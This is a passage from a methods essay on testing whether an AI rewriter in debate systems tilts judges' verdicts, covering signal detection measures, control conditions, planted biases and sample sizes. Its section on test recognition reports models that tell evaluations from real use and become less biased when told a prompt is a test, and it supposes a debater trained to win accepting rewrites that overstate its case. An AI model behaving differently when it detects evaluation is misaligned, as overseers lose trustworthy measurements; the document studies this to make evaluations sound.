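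One judge can still read several debates. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which each reader saw a mixture of human-written and AI-assisted paragraphs, but never two on the same political proposition. Similarly, a judge could read debate 1 raw and debate 2 rewritten. Seeing one style may affect how people react to the next, so the analysis is worth repeating on only the first text each person read. Röttger and colleagues did this in their main study, and the effects kept the same direction.

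People who see both versions side by side judge which text is better rather than who won. El Baff, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with single arguments in an early study, *Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models*. They took arguments from the website debate.org that had failed to change the minds of liberal or conservative voters, and asked ChatGPT and a small Llama 2 model to make the arguments more effective for those readers without changing the content or the stance. Three liberals and two conservatives then compared 100 of the originals with two rewrites each.

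The conservatives preferred the original 3% of the time and the liberals 8%, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a five-point scale of effectiveness, the originals averaged 2.2 among conservatives and 2.5 among liberals, while the rewrites averaged between 3.3 and 3.7. These results are weak evidence of what a neutral rewriter would do, because El Baff and colleagues chose the originals for being ineffective and asked the models to make them more persuasive. The models are also long out of date.

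A classifier trained to predict effectiveness had scored the rewrites for conservatives as slightly worse than the originals, on average, yet conservative readers clearly preferred the rewrites. A text score can therefore be wrong even about which version readers prefer. The readers also rated how consistent each rewrite was with the original, and the averages were only 3.0 to 3.8 out of 5, so people can prefer a rewrite without thinking it especially faithful.

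### Accuracy and tilt

On questions with known answers, researchers can use the same verdicts to measure whether rewriting makes judges more or less accurate. They should report accuracy separately from any advantage to one side, because either can change without the other.

Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate a judge's sensitivity from their response bias. Sensitivity is how well the judge tells debates in which A is right from debates in which B is right. Response bias is how readily the judge picks A, regardless of who is right. A judge who always picks A has a strong response bias and no sensitivity, but is still right half the time if A is right half the time.

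Let *H* be the share of debates that A wins when A is right, and *F* the share that A wins when B is right. The usual measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is *d*′, and a judge who can't tell the two kinds of debate apart scores zero. Response bias is *c*, which is zero for a judge with no lean and negative for one who leans towards A.

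Suppose that A is right in half of the debates. The table compares the raw debates with the results of two invented rewriters.

| | A wins when right (*H*) | A wins when wrong (*F*) | A's wins overall | Accuracy | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw debates | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Rewriter 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Rewriter 2 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |

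Rewriter 1 raises A's win rate by ten points but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the extra mistakes when B is right cancel the extra correct verdicts when A is right. A team that checked only accuracy would approve it. Rewriter 2 favours neither side, but it makes true and false cases harder to tell apart, perhaps by blurring the details that showed which ones were false.

Accuracy can also fall when sensitivity hasn't changed. If judges kept the raw sensitivity of 1.05 but leaned towards A strongly enough for A to win 81% of debates, their accuracy would drop from 70% to 63%, even though they would distinguish the two kinds of debate as well as before. The remedy would be to remove the lean rather than give them clearer arguments.

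For this to work, side A has to be defined by something other than having the right answer, such as arguing for the motion. If A were always right, its win rate would be the judges' accuracy. The formulas also assume that judges' impressions follow normal curves of equal width in both kinds of debate, so *H* and *F* are worth reporting as well.

### Debates with a changed style on one side

Liu and colleagues at Brown University ran the closest experiment with human judges and two-sided debates, although it had no rewriter. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each six-turn debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each judge read one debate, but not the story, and picked the side that seemed to be accusing the real culprit. Judges earned 50 cents for a correct answer. The analysis covered 369 judges.

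Each story had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones. To make an altered debate, an AI system rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four styles and left the other side's text unchanged. The rewritten side could use jargon, pad its case with extra detail, rely on fallacies, or keep returning to the facts from its opening turn to anchor the judge on them.

| What the judges read | Judges | Picked side A |
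|---|---|---|
| Neither side altered | 72 | 70.8% |
| Only A altered | 148 | 66.9% |
| Only B altered | 149 | 49.7% |

This is the four-group design without the group in which both sides change. The reported shift of 8.6 points towards the altered side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) is half the gap between the last two rows, so it averages over the two sides. The first row suggests that they may have fared very differently. Compared with the unaltered debates, side A did about 4 points worse with the new styles, and side B did about 21 points better. With only 72 judges, the unaltered figure could easily be off by ten points, so A may have gained a little. Still, the data don't confirm that the styles helped both sides equally, even though the 8.6-point average could suggest it.

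The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, and none was statistically significant alone. Some of the effect may not be due to style, because the padded arguments contained an extra supporting reason and the anchoring ones placed the facts differently.

Before any person read the debates, the researchers also gave each altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one switched to the altered side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated it again. The experiment is good evidence that style can change human verdicts, but because of this filter it probably overstates the effect of ordinary jargon or padding. A team testing a rewriter should use every debate it samples, because keeping only rewrites that had already changed an AI judge's verdict would inflate the result in the same way.

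### Speaking order and the judges' sensitivity

Judges in the detective debates were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. They therefore picked the first speaker, always Side A, 63% of the time when it was right and 59% of the time when it was wrong. In signal detection theory, that gives a sensitivity of only about 0.1 and a clear lean towards the first speaker (*c* = −0.28). Overall, the judges were right 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

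Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between 63% and 41% to speaking order, but each story was run in only one order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also reflect differences between the two pairs of stories. Side A may have had the stronger case in most of the stories, whether or not it was right. The six AI judges provide some evidence against this, since they chose side A in only 9 of their 24 verdicts on the unaltered debates, but AI judges can have position preferences of their own. Running each story in both orders would have settled the question.

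If judges can barely tell which side is right in the raw debates, a rewriter that removes the decisive evidence can hardly lower their accuracy, so the test will make it look harmless. A team measuring a rewriter's effect on accuracy should first check that its judges do clearly better than chance on the raw versions.

Of the judges who explained their choice mainly by physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the others. This might mean that a rewriter should take special care to keep concrete details, but most of these explanations came from the two stories with the highest overall accuracy.

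Asking judges whether a debate seemed slanted is a poor substitute for comparing their verdicts. After giving their verdict, 55% of the judges who had read an altered debate said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% of the first group could say which side had the altered style. Those who could were less likely to have picked that side (48% against 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the bias may have led judges to discount the argument. Judges may also have been more willing to call a side biased after deciding against it.

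Even the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and judges who said they were familiar with the style were as likely as other judges to follow it.

### Readers' impressions of AI-assisted writing

Röttger and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on single paragraphs. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote its own version from either the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph. When given the paragraph, it was told to "rewrite" or "improve" it without changing the length. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT in mid-2025.

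The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, then rated the human and AI-assisted paragraphs on 29 questions about the text and its author. About ten readers rated each paragraph.

AI assistance changed the average answer to every question. On scales from 0 to 100, the writers seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. Their paragraphs seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. The writers also seemed friendlier, less angry and better educated. All three models had much the same effects.

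These averages include paragraphs that a model wrote from only a rating or a few bullet points, so they probably exaggerate the effect a rewriter would have. Röttger and colleagues found that the average size of the change across 20 of the scales was 10.5 points when the model was given only the rating, 10.2 with the bullet points, 6.0 when it improved the full paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote the paragraph. The changes were roughly half as large when the model had the full text.

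AI made the biggest difference to how confident people seemed when their own paragraphs sounded least confident. Writers at the 10th percentile for confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained 2.6. If a rewriter has the same effect, it will mostly help whichever debater wrote less assertively. Some of the difference may be due to chance, though, because some of the lowest-rated paragraphs happened to get harsh readers.

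Röttger and colleagues measured how AI changed readers' impressions of individual writers, and did not ask readers to choose between two opponents. Their results show which impressions a rewriter is likely to change, but not how many extra wins those changes would produce.

### Approval by the author and instructions to preserve stance

A debate system could ask each debater to approve its rewritten argument before the judge sees it. The writers in this study had that chance, but they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly with small changes. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and about half of those who preferred it said that it reflected their opinion better. Yet readers' impressions of the writers matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less closely when AI had helped with the writing. When asked in general terms, most writers objected to AI making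 their views seem more extreme.

In a second study with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues added warnings, for example that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. These writers edited and chose the AI's text about as often as those in the first study. An AI debater might read more carefully than these volunteers, but if its training rewards winning, it has a reason to object to a rewrite that weakens its case and to accept one that overstates it.

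The researchers then tried to fix the problem by adding 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI assistance makes opinions seem more extreme and telling it not to distort the writer's stance. The effect on apparent extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The models in this study wrote from bullet points and never saw the writer's paragraph, so they had little evidence of how strongly the writer had put the case. The instruction might work better for a rewriter that has the full text. When Belem and colleagues gave models full sentences and told them to keep the level of certainty, that instruction helped somewhat.

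Another method cut the effect to 3.4 points. The researchers trained two models on the readers' ratings. One predicted how extreme a draft would seem, and the other used the bullet points to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The system generated several drafts and chose the one closest to the level predicted for the writer's paragraph, penalizing drafts that were too extreme more than those that were too mild. A rewriter could use a simpler version, since it has the raw argument and wouldn't need to predict from bullet points how extreme it sounds.

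As a side effect, the method removed about a quarter of the gains in apparent confidence and clarity, and the share of writers who preferred the AI's text fell from 59% to 49%. In these ratings, people who seemed more extreme also tended to seem clearer and more confident. If the same holds in debates, a rewriter may be unable to make arguments much clearer without making them seem more extreme.

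### Trust and persuasion

Two further experiments tested whether the changed impressions affect what readers do. In the first, 802 readers played a game with real money. In each round, they read a paragraph and decided how much of 20 pence to give its author. They were told that the author would receive three times that amount and could return some of it, so giving more meant trusting the author more. Readers gave 1.56 pence more to authors who had AI help than to those who wrote without it.

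In the second, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The study's closest result to a verdict is that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position, on a scale from 0 to 100, than human-written ones did.

Röttger and colleagues took half the paragraphs from the pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most, and half from the pairs in which it had changed them least. AI added 2.49 pence of trust and 2.87 points of persuasion where the change was large, and 0.58 pence of trust and no significant persuasion where it was small. The researchers conclude that the effects come from the distortion rather than from AI assistance as such.

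That is plausible, but the amount of distortion wasn't randomly assigned. AI changed impressions most when the original was weak, so the high-distortion pairs probably contain many poor human paragraphs. Almost any competent new version would be more persuasive than these, whether or not it distorted the writer's views. In both experiments, the AI paragraphs were also all written from bullet points, and the researchers left out pairs where writers preferred their own text. Both choices make the results less representative of a rewriter, which works from the full argument without needing anyone's approval.

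The persuasion study also shows why a team needs the group in which both sides are rewritten. A rewritten paragraph that persuades readers better on its own may have no advantage over an opposing paragraph that has improved by the same amount.

### Court interpreters

Court interpreters perform a human version of the rewriting step. They restate a witness's testimony in the language of the court, and jurors who don't know the original language judge the witness by the restatement. In *The Bilingual Courtroom*, Berk-Seligson studied more than 100 hours of recordings from American courts and tested experimentally how mock jurors react to the interpreter's wording.

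One of these experiments, in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (2002), used Spanish testimony with an English interpretation. Interpreters can make witnesses sound more or less polite than they were, for instance by turning "No" into "No, sir", and in the experiment this changed the mock jurors' impressions of the witness. Tang (2023), in *How the Speech Style of Court Interpreters Impacts Citizen Judges' Perceptions*, summarises three of the experiments. Jurors thought better of the witness when the interpretation was polite or very formal, and worse when it contained hedges. The Open University's *Remaining impartial*, a course page on court interpreting, adds that mock jurors generally found witnesses less intelligent or trustworthy when the interpreter used the passive voice.

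The result for formality suggests that findings about ordinary speech may not apply to rewritten arguments. In earlier experiments by O'Barr, witnesses who spoke for themselves seemed less convincing and less competent when their style was excessively correct. When witnesses spoke through an interpreter, a very formal style had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that stiff language sounds affected from a witness but professional from an interpreter. Similarly, a style that hurts a debater in a raw debate might help once judges know that a rewriter chose the words.

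Those experiments measured impressions of the witness, while Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues (2000), in *Well…ah…*, collected verdicts from Hispanic mock jurors. A prosecution witness testified in English, or in Spanish with an English interpretation, and either spoke plainly or hedged and hesitated. When the testimony was interpreted, 47% of jurors convicted the defendant if the witness spoke plainly and 34% if he hedged and hesitated. The experiment varied the witness's style, not the interpreter's accuracy. But if an interpreter had smoothed out the hesitant testimony and jurors had reacted as they did to the plain version, the conviction rate would have risen by 13 points. The effect also depended on the juror's dominant language.

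Using an interpreter did not change the verdicts in that experiment. *Defending Yourself Through Someone Else* also compared a defendant's testimony in English with testimony through an interpreter, and did not find the expected change in jurors' perceptions. These results are consistent with the others, because the wording of a restatement can decide a case without changing the average verdict. A test that only compares interpreted with uninterpreted testimony could miss this effect.

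Tang's own experiment changed only the interpreter's style. Participants in Taiwan, which had just introduced citizen judges for serious crimes, listened to a recording of a mock trial with a foreign defendant. The interpreter hedged and hesitated in one version but not in the other. Those who heard the hesitant interpreter found the defendant less trustworthy and less convincing, and on average recommended a harsher sentence.

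Tang then interviewed the participants about the interpreter, and most people in both groups were satisfied. Those who heard the hesitant version thought the interpreter was faithfully conveying the defendant's emotions, while those who heard the fluent version thought a neutral delivery was right for a courtroom. None of them could understand the defendant's original words.

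## Control conditions that show what caused a tilt

One side may do better after rewriting because the rewriter favours it, or because of chance, flaws in the test materials, or a difference in how well the two sides wrote. Researchers can rule out each of the last three with a control. Most controls need only extra rewrites and text scores, so a team can run them before recruiting more judges.

### Repeating the rewrite unchanged

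The simplest control is to run the rewriter again on the same arguments, with the same labels, order and instructions. Any difference between the outputs is due to chance, so it shows how large a difference the test can produce when nothing has changed.

Suppose a team has an AI rewrite one debate ten times and measures the gap between the shares of points that the two sides keep. The gap has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between runs. If the team splits the runs at random into two groups of five, the difference between the group averages has a standard deviation of 6 × √(2/5), or about 3.8 percentage points. So if the team compares five runs with the original labels to five with the labels swapped, a difference of four percentage points could easily be chance. If the team averages the difference over 100 such debates, its standard deviation falls to about 0.4 percentage points,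 and a four-point effect would be clear.

The team can also run its full analysis on these random halves, as if one half had swapped labels. If far more than 5% of the splits show a significant effect, the analysis is faulty, perhaps because it treats repeated rewrites of one debate as independent evidence.

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows why this baseline matters. Eleven models judged whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a claim, before and after another model rewrote the claim. Each model answered ten times. Even when the rewriter was asked only to correct the grammar, the majority answer changed for 3% to 12% of claims, depending on the model and the evidence. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model that is evenly split on a claim can give a different majority in the next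 ten answers without any rewriting. A second set of answers to the original claims would show how many changes to expect from chance alone.

### Rewriting the rewrite

Researchers can use a language model to make matched test materials, for example by turning an argument for a policy into a mirrored argument against it. But the model may also fix typos and smooth the prose, so the new text differs from the original in more than its conclusion.

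*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how a feature of a text, such as its length or sentiment, affects the scores it gets from reward models, which rate answers during the training of other AI systems. A language model changes the feature, then changes it back. The method compares the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so both texts have the same polish.

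Let *y* be a text that has the feature, *E*<sub>0</sub> an edit that removes it, *E*<sub>1</sub> an edit that adds it, and *r* the score. The usual comparison and the double-rewrite comparison are

$$r(y) - r(E_0(y)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(E_1(E_0(y))) - r(E_0(y))$$

To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review shouldn't affect its score. One review with added typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. The usual comparison, between the original and the first rewrite, would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across all the reviews, the error in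 the usual comparison grew as the researchers added more typos, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The proof that the method works assumes that the model's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature being studied. The first assumption is doubtful for mirrored arguments. If the model adds hedges when it argues against a minimum wage but not when it argues for one, the hedges don't cancel. The researchers suspect this kind of bias in the rewriter, and the model that makes their materials may share it. *VoirDire* (2026) also warns that rewrites can pass checks and still contain unintended changes that distort a comparison of pairs.

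The first assumption also fails if changes build up with each pass, because one text in the comparison has been through the model twice and the other once. Belem and colleagues found that increases in certainty built up in this way when they paraphrased sentences repeatedly. Researchers can reduce this problem by starting half of the pairs from arguments for the policy and half from arguments against it. Each position then gets the extra pass equally often, and the accumulated changes cancel out if they are the same for both.

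Double rewriting is a control for test materials and can't replace the comparison of raw and rewritten debates. It cancels out the changes the model makes to every text, but those changes can also cause a tilt. For example, if one side's raw arguments contain more typos, correcting them may help that side win, and comparing two rewrites would hide this effect.

### A human editor and a second model

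Suppose side A loses five points after rewriting. The model may have caused the loss, or the standard form may suit side B's arguments better, in which case any competent editor would produce the same result. To find out which, the team can ask skilled editors to restate the same arguments with the same instructions, template and length limit.

If A also loses five points with the human editors, the template or the instructions probably caused the loss. If A loses only one point, the model probably caused most of the tilt. Editors have opinions too, so the team should use several with different politics and assign debates to them at random. The students whose revisions Abdulhai and colleagues studied are a less suitable comparison, because they were revising their own essays and knew what they had meant.

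Using a second model is cheaper than using human editors, but agreement between models is weaker evidence. Each of the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested turned between 9% and 29% of the arguments against nuclear energy into posts in favour of it, but turned no more than 2% of the arguments in favour into posts against it. The arguments against may have been easier to misread, or the models may have learned the same leaning from similar training data. If human editors reversed hardly any of these arguments, a learned leaning would be the more likely explanation.

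Repeating a test with a second model can also show whether the result depends on the choice of rewriter. Wu and colleagues did this for part of their experiment. When the instructions asked for a more cautious tone, the judging model's support for correct claims rose by 5.4 percentage points with the first rewriter and 5.6 with the second, so this effect seems to come from the instruction. When the instructions asked for text that would impress reviewers, support for incorrect claims fell by 2.1 points with the first rewriter and 0.3 with the second. This effect may depend on the model, although the difference between the two rewriters could be chance.

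### Planting a known bias

Finding no tilt means little if the test couldn't have detected one. Researchers can check this by making the rewriter biased on purpose.

Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with gemma-3-12b-it by adding a sentence to its instructions. They used six viewpoints, from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent, and also tested the original instructions, which gave no viewpoint. The more liberal the viewpoint, the further the edited posts moved towards traditionally liberal positions. The trend was clearest for posts about Hillary Clinton, which became more favourable, and posts about Donald Trump, which became less favourable. The model's usual shift in favour of abortion weakened as the viewpoint became more conservative, and eventually reversed.

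Using several strengths of instructed bias is better than using only the most extreme one, because even a crude test would detect a strong bias. But nobody knows how large a shift the instruction "You lean liberal" should cause, so this check shows only that the measure moves in the right direction.

To check whether the test also measures the size of a tilt correctly, a team can plant a known bias in the rewritten text. Suppose each side makes ten points, and the team deletes one of A's surviving points in a random fifth of the debates. A's average share of points kept should fall by two percentage points (10% × 0.2), and the test should find a drop of about that size. Deleting B's points instead should produce the opposite result. Ideally, the people analysing the data don't know which side lost points.

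The team should also plant errors that text scores are likely to miss, such as removing the passport detail from the holiday debate. If removing such details changes no verdicts, either the details mattered less than the team thought or the judges aren't reading closely enough to reveal a tilt.

### Removing instructions one at a time

If the tilt is real, the rewriter's instructions are the easiest cause to fix. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced a bias to a single instruction when they audited "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to add context to posts.

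X publishes the instructions for this feature, including four guidelines on what makes a good response. The researchers gave Grok these instructions and 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok explained each post five times and made three claims each time, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

For the pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For the pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38).

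They then repeated the test with each guideline removed in turn. Only the third, which told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", made a significant difference to this gap. Including it widened the gap by 20 points (95% interval 11 to 28), and without it the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so a team that only searched the instructions for opinions on abortion would have missed it.

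Adding context is a different task from rewriting, but the method is the same. The method's main weakness is that it can miss instructions with overlapping effects. If "be concise" and "leave out background" both make a rewriter drop the same kind of point, removing only one of them changes nothing, because the other still has its effect. Testing every combination of four instructions would reveal this, but it takes 16 versions of the prompt instead of five.

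### Separating equalisation from a preference for a side

A rewriter that mainly helps weak writing, as AI assistance did in Röttger and colleagues' study, can look as if it favours one side. If it adds seven points to the worse writer's chance of winning, and A is the worse writer in 80% of the debates, the average tilt towards A is

$$0.8 \times 7 - 0.2 \times 7 = 4.2$$

To separate this effect from a preference for A, researchers can write a clear and a clumsy version of each argument, keeping the content the same, and test all four combinations. The table shows the tilt towards A, in percentage points, for three invented rewriters.

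| Raw arguments | Rewriter 1 | Rewriter 2 | Rewriter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| A clumsy, B clear | +7 | +9 | +9 |
| A clear, B clumsy | −7 | −5 | −5 |
| Both clumsy | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| Average | 0 | +2 | +2 |

Rewriter 1 only evens out differences in writing quality. Rewriter 2 does this by the same amount but also gives A two points, however well the sides write. Rewriter 3 treats both sides' clear arguments equally, but it raises A's clumsy arguments by nine points and B's by five. Rewriters 2 and 3 have the same average tilt and give the same results when only one side writes clumsily. They differ only when both sides write equally well or equally badly, so a team that tested only unequal pairs couldn't tell them apart. Clearer writing from the debaters would remove Rewriter 3's tilt but not Rewriter 2's.

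If a language model makes the clumsy version from a human text, it should then make the clear version from the clumsy one, so that both versions have been through the model, as in RATE.

An easier method is to have readers rate the writing in ordinary debates, then adjust for the ratings statistically. But ratings are imprecise, so the adjustment usually removes only part of the effect of equalisation. In the 80% example, the remainder would look like a preference for A.

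### Checking that the content survived

A rewriter may also help one side by changing what the other side said. People can compare each raw argument with its rewrite, but they often disagree about what counts as a change. In Wu and colleagues' study, four researchers checked 282 rewritten claims without knowing which instructions had produced them. They found the meaning preserved in 82% of their judgements.

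Two researchers checked each of 109 claims, and they gave the same answer for 79% of them. That sounds high, but 83% of the answers for these claims were "preserved", so two people answering at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was

$$\kappa = \frac{0.789 - 0.718}{1 - 0.718} \approx 0.25$$

Wu and colleagues point out that kappa is low when one answer is much more common, and that another measure, less affected by this, gave 0.71 for the same data. The percentages imply that both researchers found a change in 7 claims and only one did in another 23. The researchers agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed.

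The researchers also differed in strictness, with the strictest finding a change in 33% of claims and the most lenient in 5%. If the strictest had checked all of A's arguments and the most lenient all of B's, a fair rewriter would have seemed to damage A's arguments far more often. Each person should therefore check both sides of the same debates.

It also matters what counts as a change. Wu and colleagues counted an edit as a change only if some possible evidence could support one version of the claim but not the other. By this rule, turning "20% better" into "approximately 20% better" is a change, but turning "consistently outperforms" into "arguably outperforms" is not. The rule is too lenient for a debate, where the second edit could undermine an opponent's reply. A better test might be whether the opponent's reply still answers the rewritten claim.

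Small hedges can affect verdicts too. When the instructions called for a cautious tone, all eleven models became more likely to accept claims that the evidence contradicted, by 2 to 9 percentage points. For one of the models, the researchers excluded rewrites with hedges just before numbers or comparisons, and the effect remained. A rewriter that adds hedges could therefore help a side that is making false claims, even if its edits look harmless.

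### Whether the rewriter recognises the test

All these controls rely on the rewriter behaving the same way in a test as in real use, but current models can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguish internally between tests and real use.

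Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a certain number would trigger a donation to a good cause and a lower one a donation to a bad cause, or the reverse. Most models' estimates leaned towards the good cause. When the researchers added a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias shrank in almost all the models they retested. It nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rewriter that recognises a test might likewise seem fairer than it is in ordinary use.

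Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that models used "they" more and "he" less when a prompt mentioned gender or looked like a typical test question. The models may just have been imitating the language that usually surrounds such questions, which is a simpler explanation than that they worked out someone was testing them. Either way, a rewriter's results on obvious tests may not apply to real debates.

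Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on hiring decisions. Models that showed almost no racial or gender bias in simple tests developed gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and culture. The details may have caused the bias directly, rather than by making the test harder for the models to recognise, but the simple tests failed to detect it either way.

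The safest test materials are real debates from the system, with only the label, order or attribution changed. Each run starts in a fresh session, so the swap doesn't reveal the test. The debaters should be the models used in practice, because Li and colleagues found that transcripts by some models looked more like real use than those by others. The rewriter also needs all the instructions it normally uses. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, adding the standard instructions from Anthropic's chat product cut the bias of two Claude models by more than half.

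Mirrored arguments and invented policies are harder to disguise as real debates. A team can ask a separate model to sort the test debates from real ones, and revise the test debates if the model does much better than chance. The team can also repeat some runs with a note saying that they are a test. If the note changes the gap between the sides, the rewriter is responding to signs of testing, and a result of no bias on artificial materials deserves little trust.

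## How many debates and judges a small tilt requires

Even a well-controlled test will miss a small tilt if it has too few verdicts or too few debates. In a study with a few hundred judges, chance alone can move a side's win rate by several percentage points. Detecting a two-point tilt takes thousands of verdicts spread over hundreds of debates.

### Significance, power and the minimum detectable effect

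Suppose *n* judges read raw debates and *n* others read rewritten ones, with one verdict each. Each group is an arm of the study. If side A wins about half the time, its win rate in one arm has a variance of 0.25/*n*, so the difference between the two arms has a variance of 0.5/*n*. The square root of that variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured tilt and the true one:

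$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

With 400 verdicts per arm, the standard error is 3.5 points.

A result is significant at the 5% level if a rewriter with no tilt would produce a difference that large, in either direction, in fewer than 5% of studies. The measured tilt then has to be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is the probability that a study reaches significance when there is a real tilt of a given size. If the true tilt is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies will fall short by chance, so the power is 50%. Raising it to the conventional 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, 2.8 in total. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 standard errors. Calling it δ and solving for *n* gives

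$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.5}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{3.92}{\delta^2}$$

| True tilt (points) | Verdicts per arm | Total verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 385 | 770 |
| 5 | 1,560 | 3,120 |
| 3 | 4,350 | 8,700 |
| 2 | 9,800 | 19,600 |
| 1 | 39,200 | 78,400 |

Halving the tilt quadruples the number of verdicts. (The formula gives 392 for a tilt of 10 points. The exact figure is slightly lower because a win rate of 60% varies less than one of 50%.)

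A study that is too small can also mislead when its result is significant. If the true tilt is two points and each arm has 400 verdicts, the power is only 9%. The measured tilt would have to be at least 6.9 points to be significant, more than three times the true one, and about one significant result in 15 would show a tilt towards the wrong side.

### Paired verdicts from AI judges

An AI judge can read the raw version of a debate in one session and the rewritten version in another, with no memory of the first, so its two verdicts form a pair. People usually can't provide such pairs because they remember the version they read first.

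McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the verdict changed. If *b* pairs changed in favour of A and *c* changed in favour of B, the tilt is (*b* − *c*) divided by the number of pairs, and the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Without a tilt, verdict changes should split roughly evenly between the two sides. Suppose an AI judge reads both versions of 2,000 debates and changes its verdict in 200, with 120 changes towards A and 80 towards B. The tilt is 40/2,000, or two percentage points, and the statistic is 40²/200 = 8. This is above the significance threshold of 3.84, so it is clear evidence of a tilt. A split of 110 to 90 would give a statistic of 2, which could easily arise by chance.

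If a share *k* of the pairs changes, the number of pairs needed is approximately

$$N = \frac{7.85\,k}{\delta^2}$$

A two-point tilt requires about 1,960 pairs if the verdict changes in 10% of them, 980 if it changes in 5%, and 3,900 if it changes in 20%. If the two verdicts in each pair were unrelated, half the pairs would change and the requirement would return to 9,800. Random changes in the AI judge's verdicts increase *k*, the share of pairs that change, so fewer debates are needed with a more consistent judge.

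In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied the paired and unpaired formulas to 40 comparisons between language models that had answered the same questions. The paired formula typically required less than half as many questions. Kotawala also warns that some users of standard sample-size calculators might easily make the mistake of multiplying the number for two independent groups by one minus the correlation between the paired results. With three of the five tools Kotawala checked, this gives about half the correct number. For success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 pairs instead of 1,028.

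*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used paired tests to look for bias in seven AI models' decisions on job, loan and university applications. The two applications in each pair differed in one feature, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. With 766 to 2,500 pairs per feature, and a changed decision in 5% to 20% of them, the tests found effects of 1.5 to 6.0 points.

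Their results also show that ignoring the pairing makes intervals too wide. With McNemar's test, they found 52 significant effects, but 17 of the 95% intervals they reported for those effects include zero, probably because they calculated the intervals with a method for two independent groups. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans six percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority. The reported interval ran from 2.7 to 9.3 points, although the paired test gave a *p*-value below one in a trillion. That *p*-value implies that a paired interval would have been about half as wide.

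A paired test with AI judges measures how much the rewriting tilts those judges' verdicts. Human judges may respond differently to the same rewriting, so a system that relies on human judges still needs to be tested with them.

### Interactions need more verdicts

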